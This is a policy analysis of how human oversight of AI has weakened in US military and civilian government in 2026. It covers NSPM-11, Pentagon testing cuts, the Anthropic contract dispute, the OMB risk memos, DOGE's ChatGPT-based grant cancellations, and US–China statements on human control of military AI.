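On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars", which are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and they must also test AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents these aims as compatible.

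They can be, if agencies build up testing as quickly as they buy models. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that this will happen, because NSPM-11 neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. Their criticism is mostly fair. NSPM-11 does require the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write standard testing methods within 120 days, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money, but agencies will also need people to apply those methods. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline for new models to NSPM-11. The public text says only that agencies should make them available "without delay", and the 30-day figure comes from the January strategy.

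Trump justified the new policy by writing that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The second quotation is the public text's only mention of human oversight. NSPM-11 defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. It doesn't require a person to approve any particular kind of action.

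NSPM-11 also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, National Security Memorandum 25, together with its guidance. That guidance had set minimum checks for risky uses of AI and banned others, including removing a human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had backed a similar principle in the 2025 defence act's statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons, which survives because a president can't rescind a statute.

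### The revision that was due in September

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required him to review it every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Hegseth a letter about the "compressed" timetable. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Gallego warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, and said that an enemy could deliberately trigger an accident to get a host country to expel American forces.

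The Pentagon had not publicly issued the update by early December, three months after the deadline. It did finish other guidance in that period. New procedures for writing software with the help of AI took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

The 2023 text is still the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say what the revision changes. The delay may be because officials disagree or are waiting for Congress, or because they put the important changes in the classified annex that NSPM-11 also ordered. The Pentagon did not rush out a new public version, so Gallego's worry about haste has not come true in that form.

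Meanwhile the department is building the organisation that will use many of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced a single command for autonomous and robotic systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo that Vincent obtained, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate. These authorities concern purchasing and organisation, not permission to fire, but the plan shows how officials can prepare to bypass a slow legislature when a programme is urgent.

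### Fewer people to check

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to about 45. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year, but he did not present it as a response to a rival.

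This cut weakened Directive 3000.09, although the directive's text stayed the same. The 2023 text relies on the testing office to set standards for trials of autonomous weapons, judge whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, and direct further tests after changes. The cut roughly halved the staff available for this work just before the department began to adopt AI much faster. Some of the lost jobs may well have been redundant, as Hegseth said, but with more systems to test, the remaining staff would have had to become much more productive just to keep up.

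The department had also cut its civilian-harm staff, and Gallego asked whether its autonomous warfare group had anyone dedicated to that work.

The GAO's audit, published on 14 October 2026, covers the office of the chief digital and AI officer, which both speeds up the adoption of AI and oversees its responsible use. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. The Pentagon then moved the post under the research office. The move made it easier for one official to coordinate AI work, but it put the main overseer of responsible AI inside the office that also runs the effort to remove barriers to adopting AI.

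In February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The military services are supposed to do most of the checking themselves. The count clearly doesn't include every agent that staff have built on GenAI.mil.

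Nearly half of the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a meeting schedule and address its staff shortage, which is not new. The Pentagon had planned to label its AI jobs by September 2026 so that it could count the people in them, but said it needed more money. An earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining the AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

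The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles of responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The projects included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

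Ten answers are too few to give a reliable rate for hundreds of projects. A project without a matching requirement might also have similar protections under another name, such as ordinary software safety rules. Still, the department's own staff were describing their own projects, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Suppliers can also act as a safeguard by prohibiting certain uses of their products. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon tested how well this works when the customer is a military that believes it is in a race.

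For a time, Anthropic was the only company whose advanced model the Pentagon had cleared for its most highly classified networks. It accepted military work, including intelligence analysis and planning, but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying.

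Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Its officials knew more about how Claude fails than almost anyone in the government. But Anthropic was also an unelected company with commercial reasons to protect its reputation.

The Pentagon replied that the law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. An officer who discovers during an operation that a model will refuse a task has a real problem. But the Pentagon's argument depends on existing law being a sufficient limit. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time.

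The designation was an odd way to handle this disagreement. Central Command relied on Claude in the Iran campaign, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and that made little sense if Claude was a danger to military systems. If the Pentagon simply disliked the terms, it could have let the contract end. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

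The Pentagon could get around the limits without winning in court. On 1 May it increased the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This made the military less vulnerable to a supplier failing or withdrawing. It also meant that one company's refusal would no longer deny the Pentagon a capability. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department did not add testers, lawyers or facilities to match the larger number of suppliers.

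NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which American forces depend. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but its head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. These reporting requirements for keeping an uncooperative supplier are stricter than any the January strategy is publicly known to set for waiving a test.

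Supplier limits were a weak safeguard in this case because they worked only while the Pentagon had no substitute. They might have lasted longer if several suppliers had insisted on the same terms. The dispute is only partial evidence about the effects of foreign rivalry, because the two sides were mainly arguing over who should set the limits. A government with no foreign competitor might also object to a contractor's veto.

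### Did removing rules make adoption faster?

Officials have a reasonable case that many of the old rules protected nobody. Some required staff to repeat security paperwork for software that another office had already approved. Slow purchasing can also make a system more dangerous, as Senate investigators found with NORAD's warning computers in 1980. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the new approach, agree that removing non-statutory barriers was long overdue. Supporters of the autonomous weapons review have trouble naming a bad weapon that it stopped.

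But the results so far don't suggest that rules were the main obstacle. The January strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed it and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August, though it had announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network, in June. The half-year deadline may have been too ambitious, or the department may have lacked the trained people and usable data that the projects needed, which waiving rules could not provide.

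This fits adoption-capacity theory, since changing how a headquarters plans a campaign is much harder than giving its staff a chatbot. Kane and Chaudhry expect advanced uses to stay in a few enthusiastic offices until the department invests in training, evaluation and policy. They also argue that operators will avoid a model if nobody has studied how it fails, so rushing tests can slow adoption. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly treated responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation.

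If that is right, the department has given up some protection for less speed than it expected. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only a few months and some of the priority projects are secret. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without waivers, and record how long each took and how often it failed.

### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked to be told about changes to Directive 3000.09 instead of writing the policy itself. The 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws make it harder to repeal the directive secretly, but Congress would still have to pass another law to stop a change.

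Some members of Congress wanted to go further in the defence bill for 2027. In the summer of 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). For the rules to become law, both chambers still have to agree on the same text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The GAO separately suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI that it had left unfinished.

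The Barrier Removal Board would be unable to override a requirement set by statute, but the department could still weaken it. The department shrank the testing office and the civilian-harm programme even though both have a basis in law.

### Repealed, waived, diluted or kept

| Safeguard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in weapons | Kept in the public text, with a revision overdue |
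| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Kept, with wider exemptions and an easier waiver since 2023 |
| Biden's 2024 rules on AI in national security | Repealed |
| Non-statutory testing and contracting rules | Open to waiver, with no public list of waivers |
| Independent operational testing | Diluted by staff cuts |
| Oversight of responsible AI | Diluted by vacancies and a narrower definition |
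| Prevention of civilian harm | Diluted, although the law requires the programme |
| Limits set by suppliers | Largely removed by contract terms and the use of more suppliers |

Dilution is the most common outcome for these safeguards, as adoption-capacity theory predicted. The best-known safeguard, Directive 3000.09, has survived in writing. It is also one of the least burdensome, because it applies to few systems and requires approval before a weapon enters service rather than before each shot.

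Rivalry was clearly part of the reasoning. Hegseth called military AI a race in an order to his commanders, and Trump cited competitors in NSPM-11. But the testing office's staff was halved to save money, eight months before the strategy, and Hegseth's objection to "equitable AI" was ideological. Neither the order nor NSPM-11 justified looser checks by citing measured gains in reliability. The changes also applied to the whole department at once. If fear of a particular rival had driven them directly, they should have been strongest in the commands that face China, but the same 30-day target for new models applied to offices that handle payroll.

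## AI agents in civilian government

Offices that pay benefits, collect taxes or award grants have no enemy trying to outpace them, so if human review weakens there too, military rivalry can't be the only cause. Civilian work also leaves better evidence of human review than military targeting does, because people who lose a benefit or a grant can go to court, and a court can make officials explain under oath what they checked.

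Most of that evidence concerns simpler tools than AI agents, such as chatbots that sort applications, but governments are starting to use agents too. In November 2025 Axios reported that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, was introducing them in several divisions, including the one that hears taxpayers' appeals. The agency had lost about a quarter of its staff that year. The supplier, Salesforce, said the agents couldn't make final decisions or pay out money.

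### Two memos on risky AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI, except in national security systems. Under President Biden, OMB memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required agencies to apply a list of checks to their riskier AI by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. Under President Trump, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), replaced that memo and gave agencies until 3 April 2026, 16 months after the original deadline.

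Both memos apply to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Suppose software flags suspicious disability claims. The agency must apply the checks if staff stop payments mainly because of the flag, but it can argue that it needn't if the flag is one of many pieces of evidence. Under M-25-21, a use can count as "high-impact" even if a person reviews the output.

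M-24-10 had two lists of uses that agencies had to presume were risky. M-25-21 replaces them with one shorter list that drops elections, emotion detection, tenant screening and child custody. Some of these would still meet the general definition of a risky use, which includes access to housing, but agencies now have to recognise that themselves.

| Check | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
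| Impact assessment, testing and independent review | Required | Required |
| Human review of how the AI is performing | At least once a year | Periodically, where feasible |
| Human oversight of decisions | Agency must identify decisions the AI can't take without it | Must be "suitable" for the use |
| Testing for differences between demographic groups | Required if rights are at stake | No separate requirement |
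| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required, with exceptions | No such requirement |
| Appeal to a person | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Exemption for trials | Controlled tests only | Also small, short real-world pilots |

The waiver rule barely changed. Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a check, and the officer must give written reasons and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. But it became easier to decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, which exempts it from all the checks. In 2024 the chief AI officer had to make that decision too, with a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB. Under M-25-21 another official can make it and must notify the chief AI officer in writing.

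M-25-21 also tells agencies to let officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the project's results. This is nearly the opposite of SUBSAFE, where the manager responsible for a submarine's schedule can't waive a safety requirement. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

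Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises the similarities between the two memos, while the Federation of American Scientists calls the newer one more flexible and agency-driven. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the checks remain but agencies have more say over when they apply.

M-25-21 opens by citing an order meant to advance America's "global AI dominance", and it tells agencies to favour American products. But it names no rival country and doesn't argue for removing a safeguard because a competitor lacks it. The practical reasons it gives are reducing bureaucracy and getting value for taxpayers. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, the federal chief information officer likewise blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

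### Who met the deadline

The fullest public account of compliance is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies in April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact uses in operation and had withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, in law enforcement operations.

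Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Reclassification was more common, and a count of waivers would not include it. The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since an assistant like Copilot is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

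In 2023 GAO reported that 15 of 20 agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate information in their inventories of AI uses. Reported use more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO also found that four large departments and agencies weren't systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, so one agency could easily repeat another's mistake. All four agreed to change this.

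### 1,400 grants and a chatbot

In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of how officials used AI. According to McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the process included these steps:

1. Staff at the endowment rated how closely each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.
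2. Justin Fox, from the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), took grants that staff had rated as unrelated and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each related "at all" to DEI and requested a yes or no with a reason of under 120 characters.
3. Fox didn't define DEI for the chatbot. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh never read the applications.

ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. It also returned "yes" for a project to recover ancient religious writings from damaged manuscripts, because the writings offered insight into "Jewish thought".

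Applications to the endowment normally went through outside experts, staff, a council of private citizens and finally the chair. Chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time, but applications still received real scrutiny because several people had read each one before it reached the chair. When ChatGPT was used, the final decision did not rest on any such reading.

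The government called the chatbot an "intermediary step". Judge McMahon rejected this and found no "meaningful review" of the chatbot's reasons, according to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*. But McMahon ruled against the government because it had discriminated against viewpoints and protected groups, and because DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. A person who read carefully and applied the same test would also have broken the law. The ruling therefore doesn't give people a general right to careful human review.

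At the Department of Veterans Affairs, another DOGE employee wrote a program that used AI to find contracts to cut. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It listed over a thousand as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Department staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything, though some had only hours to argue for keeping a contract. The program's author said nobody should simply do what it recommended.

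### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

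Policies that require human oversight of government algorithms assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green reviews experiments suggesting that people mostly can't. People accept bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes add their own biases, and explanations from the software don't reliably help. The policies then do harm by reassuring the public about tools that agencies perhaps shouldn't use at all, and by shifting blame for the tools' mistakes to junior officials who had little chance of catching them.

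Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the task is suitable for one and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. The checks in M-24-10 and M-25-21 fall well short of this, because an agency can meet them without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's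 approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that catching errors is only one reason to involve a human in a decision. Someone facing the loss of a home may also deserve to be heard by a person, and an official's slowness can keep a bad policy from harming thousands of people in an afternoon. These are good reasons to require human involvement, but an agency that justified the requirement by promising accuracy can't use them to defend it.

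Green's remedy also depends on people, and an approval board that receives hundreds of proposals a year could become as rushed as the reviewers it replaced. Still, Green is right that an agency should have to test its reviewers. The Allegheny County case suggests that some reviewers would pass, though Fox and Cavanaugh, who saw only short descriptions, would probably have failed.

### Targets for agents abroad

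In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government's sectors, services and operations within two years. It said it would judge officials partly on how fast they adopted the technology. The country's data protection law lets people object to automated decisions, but it exempts government bodies. The Emirates wants to be the first government to use agents on this scale, so competition for prestige can apparently pressure officials even without a military threat.

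Britain has been more cautious. In 2025 the government said that, if trials succeeded, agents might start helping people across the country in late 2027 with tasks such as finding work. Its guidance for officials calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. But a 2025 law relaxed a near-ban on significant decisions made entirely by machine. It allows more of these decisions if people are told about them and can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. As a result, much of the human review now takes place after the decision instead of before it, and only if somebody complains.

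### Savings, staff and ideology

The American cases can be explained without a foreign rival. Asked whether he regretted that people had lost income, Cavanaugh said cutting the federal deficit was more important, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Ideology decided which grants to cut. The tax agency brought in AI agents after staff had left. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington also cited funding and staffing as pressures when FedScoop reviewed agencies' AI plans. These motives can dilute safeguards just as an arms race can.

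Rivalry may still affect whether safeguards survive. Trump replaced Biden's rules for civilian AI and, a year later, Biden's rules for military and intelligence AI. The civilian replacement kept a detailed list of checks and a route of appeal, while the military one, NSPM-11, has only broad aims for testing and control. The same president issued both, so ideology alone doesn't easily explain the difference. It is consistent with safeguards eroding faster when a government is competing with a rival.

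But civilian agencies also face more lawsuits, and their AI rules have some basis in statute. A 2020 law requires OMB to issue guidance on AI. OMB (2024) cited that law when a commenter questioned its authority to order agencies to stop using AI that failed the checks. The law doesn't list the checks, though, so each new OMB director can rewrite them.

### What has kept review real

Courts have been the strongest safeguard, though a slow one. McMahon permanently blocked the grant cancellations, and the endowment has begun restoring the money, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). That took 13 months, and by then one scholar had lost a fellowship that depended on the funding.

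An appeal can quickly help one person but may not change the system. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula, with no AI, to claim that welfare recipients owed money. It spread their annual income evenly across the year, which made people with irregular work look as if they had been overpaid. To save money, the government removed most of the checks staff had done. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that the method was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor stopped using it, and other recipients couldn't use the ruling because it wasn't public. The scheme continued until a court case in late 2019, by which time it had claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts. A right of appeal protects everyone only if the agency has to publish rulings and apply them to similar cases.

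Someone who receives a refusal letter can appeal, but may not think to ask whether software misread the file unless they know AI was involved. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people about the AI's part in such a decision. M-25-21 dropped that requirement, which may matter more than any of its other changes.

Published inventories let outsiders notice that NASA hadn't finished its review and that two agencies had reclassified uses, but they are less useful for judging performance. Homeland Security's inventory had all the required fields but gave little detail on how well its immigration enforcement tools work, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

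Auditors can investigate beyond what an inventory lists, but only if agencies cooperate. GAO spent 18 months examining DOGE's access to data at six agencies. Four gave incomplete information and two didn't engage (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). More detail emerged about the humanities grants because the people who lost them could sue, and their lawyers could question Fox and Cavanaugh under oath.

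## What rival powers do and what they have agreed

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, justified faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that claim is wrong, American officials may be loosening checks in response to recklessness that doesn't exist. Outsiders can study a rival's official policy, its officers' articles and some of its purchases, but they can rarely watch an officer decide what to do with a software recommendation.

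### China's policy, writing and purchases

In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Xi Jinping made the same case at summits in 2026, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

In 2018 China told the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva that it wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapon a military would want to buy. To count, a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to switch off, strike indiscriminately and evolve by learning. A drone that hunts tanks by itself for an hour but has an off switch would not be covered.

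Some Chinese military writers expect machines to take over much of command, while others are more doubtful. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, predicted that there would be no people fighting on future battlefields. Norinco sells robotic weapons, so he had a commercial reason to say so. For a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. The writers complained of poor military data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and many questioned whether AI was trustworthy enough for combat. Open journals are an imperfect guide, because censors control what appears in them and researchers who want funding have a reason to describe unsolved problems.

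China's political system could make its military more or less willing to let AI make decisions. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and a machine that makes its own decisions threatens that control. But the military also criticises its own officers harshly. One official slogan, the "five incapables", refers to some commanders' inability to judge a situation or make operational decisions, among other failings. If the leadership distrusts its officers, it might prefer to leave such decisions to software.

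Purchases show what the Chinese military wants, but not how it uses what it buys. A contract for targeting software, for example, seldom specifies whether an officer will spend half an hour or 20 seconds on each target. In 2021 CSET researchers examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category, and command software made up only a small share. A 2025 CSET study covered nearly 3,000 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Both studies left out secret contracts, which probably include the most sensitive command systems.

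Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at a Chinese university had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. A commander could hardly check more than a few of those scenarios, so a Chinese requirement for human review could be weakened in the same way as an American one.

### Russia and two American allies

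Russian diplomats in Geneva accept that people should keep control of weapons, but argue that each country should decide for itself what that control means, which would permit almost anything. Russia's conduct in Ukraine is stronger evidence that it is reducing human control, if Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U drone, though jamming pushes both armies to do the same.

Since 2022 Britain has opposed weapons that identify and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as vague as the American requirement for "appropriate levels" of judgement. In 2025 Britain promised a £1 billion "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons and speed up strikes. France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its defence ethics committee accepted partly autonomous ones in 2021 as long as commanders set their limits.

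Britain and France both see Russia as their main threat, and neither has dropped its stated commitment to human involvement. That is weak evidence that the commitments would survive a war, since they could keep the wording while new software gives each officer more targets to approve.

### Is the American claim about rivals true?

Russia's case gives some support to the claim in NSPM-11. In China's case, official statements and military authors' doubts are evidence against the claim, while China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon and the interest in rapid planning support it somewhat.

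Nobody outside China can test the most important part of the claim, which is what Chinese officers would do in combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no equivalent of the Israeli testimony about Lavender or the leaks about the school at Minab, and Chinese reporters can't investigate the military freely. American intelligence agencies may know more, but the public memorandum gave no evidence.

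Chinese scholars have the same difficulty with the United States. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 provided for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which makes it hard for outsiders to see how American rules on human oversight will change. It also finds that countries know little about how far their competitors keep people in control, and predicts that faster adoption by one country will prompt others to catch up. The paper is commentary and doesn't describe Chinese military practice, but it suggests that some Chinese experts view American policy much as American officials view China's, with each side treating the other's secrecy as a reason to adopt AI faster.

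### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement between China and the United States concerns nuclear weapons. Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included this affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

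It was also narrow, covering the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings and options that a leader sees before deciding. People still controlled that decision in November 1979, when test software filled NORAD's screens with a false Soviet attack. Even Perimeter would have complied, if Soviet insiders described it correctly, because officers in a bunker would have sent the launch orders.

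Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader version, a document from a summit in Seoul that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and about 60 other countries endorsed it. China's reasons aren't public. It may have disliked the wider wording or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

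American law has a similar gap. The 2025 defence act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act also mentions the validation of orders, but it includes much less about AI that interprets radar data or ranks a president's options. Biden's policy had covered these uses, and they matter more as the military connects its systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's plan for using AI to help link sensors and commanders includes nuclear command and control among its priorities.

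A statement of policy is one of the weakest forms of statute. Congress can use one to tell agencies what it wants, and legislators can cite it, but it doesn't prohibit spending or create an offence. A 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have banned the use of federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

Neither government gave up much in Lima, because leaders already have strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions away from a machine, or from anyone else. The statement may last, since the restraints that survived the Second World War were those that did little to hinder armies. But it is poor evidence that the two countries would accept a rule that slowed their forces every day.

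### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that China and the United States cooperated little further on AI after the Lima statement until Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue in 2026. After a September summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

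The White House's fact sheet didn't define an "incident", as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Suppose a Chinese cyber agent damages an American power station that the agent's operators never meant to attack. A call from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials discovered the error quickly, admitted it and were believed.

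Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about people and military AI. Bessent described it in at least two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
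- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would cover an agent that picks one truck to attack, but the second might not. If the whole Iran campaign counts as one operation, a single order from the president would satisfy the second version for all 13,000 strikes. The word "involved" is just as loose, because it covers an officer who glances at a target for 20 seconds.

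Trump gave a broader and vaguer account. At a White House news conference, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to set joint safety rules for AI, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). But in Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

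The public description of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who cited no written text. Xi's public remarks are consistent with it but too general to confirm either version. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and added in the same interview that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead. The two aims can be compatible if the rule covers only rare decisions, such as starting a war, but they would conflict if it applied to each target or each action on a network, because approval takes time that both militaries are trying to save.

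### Wider agreements

Support from the great powers for broader statements has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed the outcome of the first summit on responsible military AI, at The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the outcome of the one in Seoul. Neither endorsed the final document at the February 2026 summit in Spain, which only about 35 countries backed, according to *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP of an article by Horowitz and Kahn. These documents were never binding, so the two countries lost no legal protection by staying out, but they passed up an easy way to tell other militaries what they considered acceptable.

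American reluctance seems to come from opposition to international authority as well as fear of China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. An administration that held this view might have refused to sign even without a rival.

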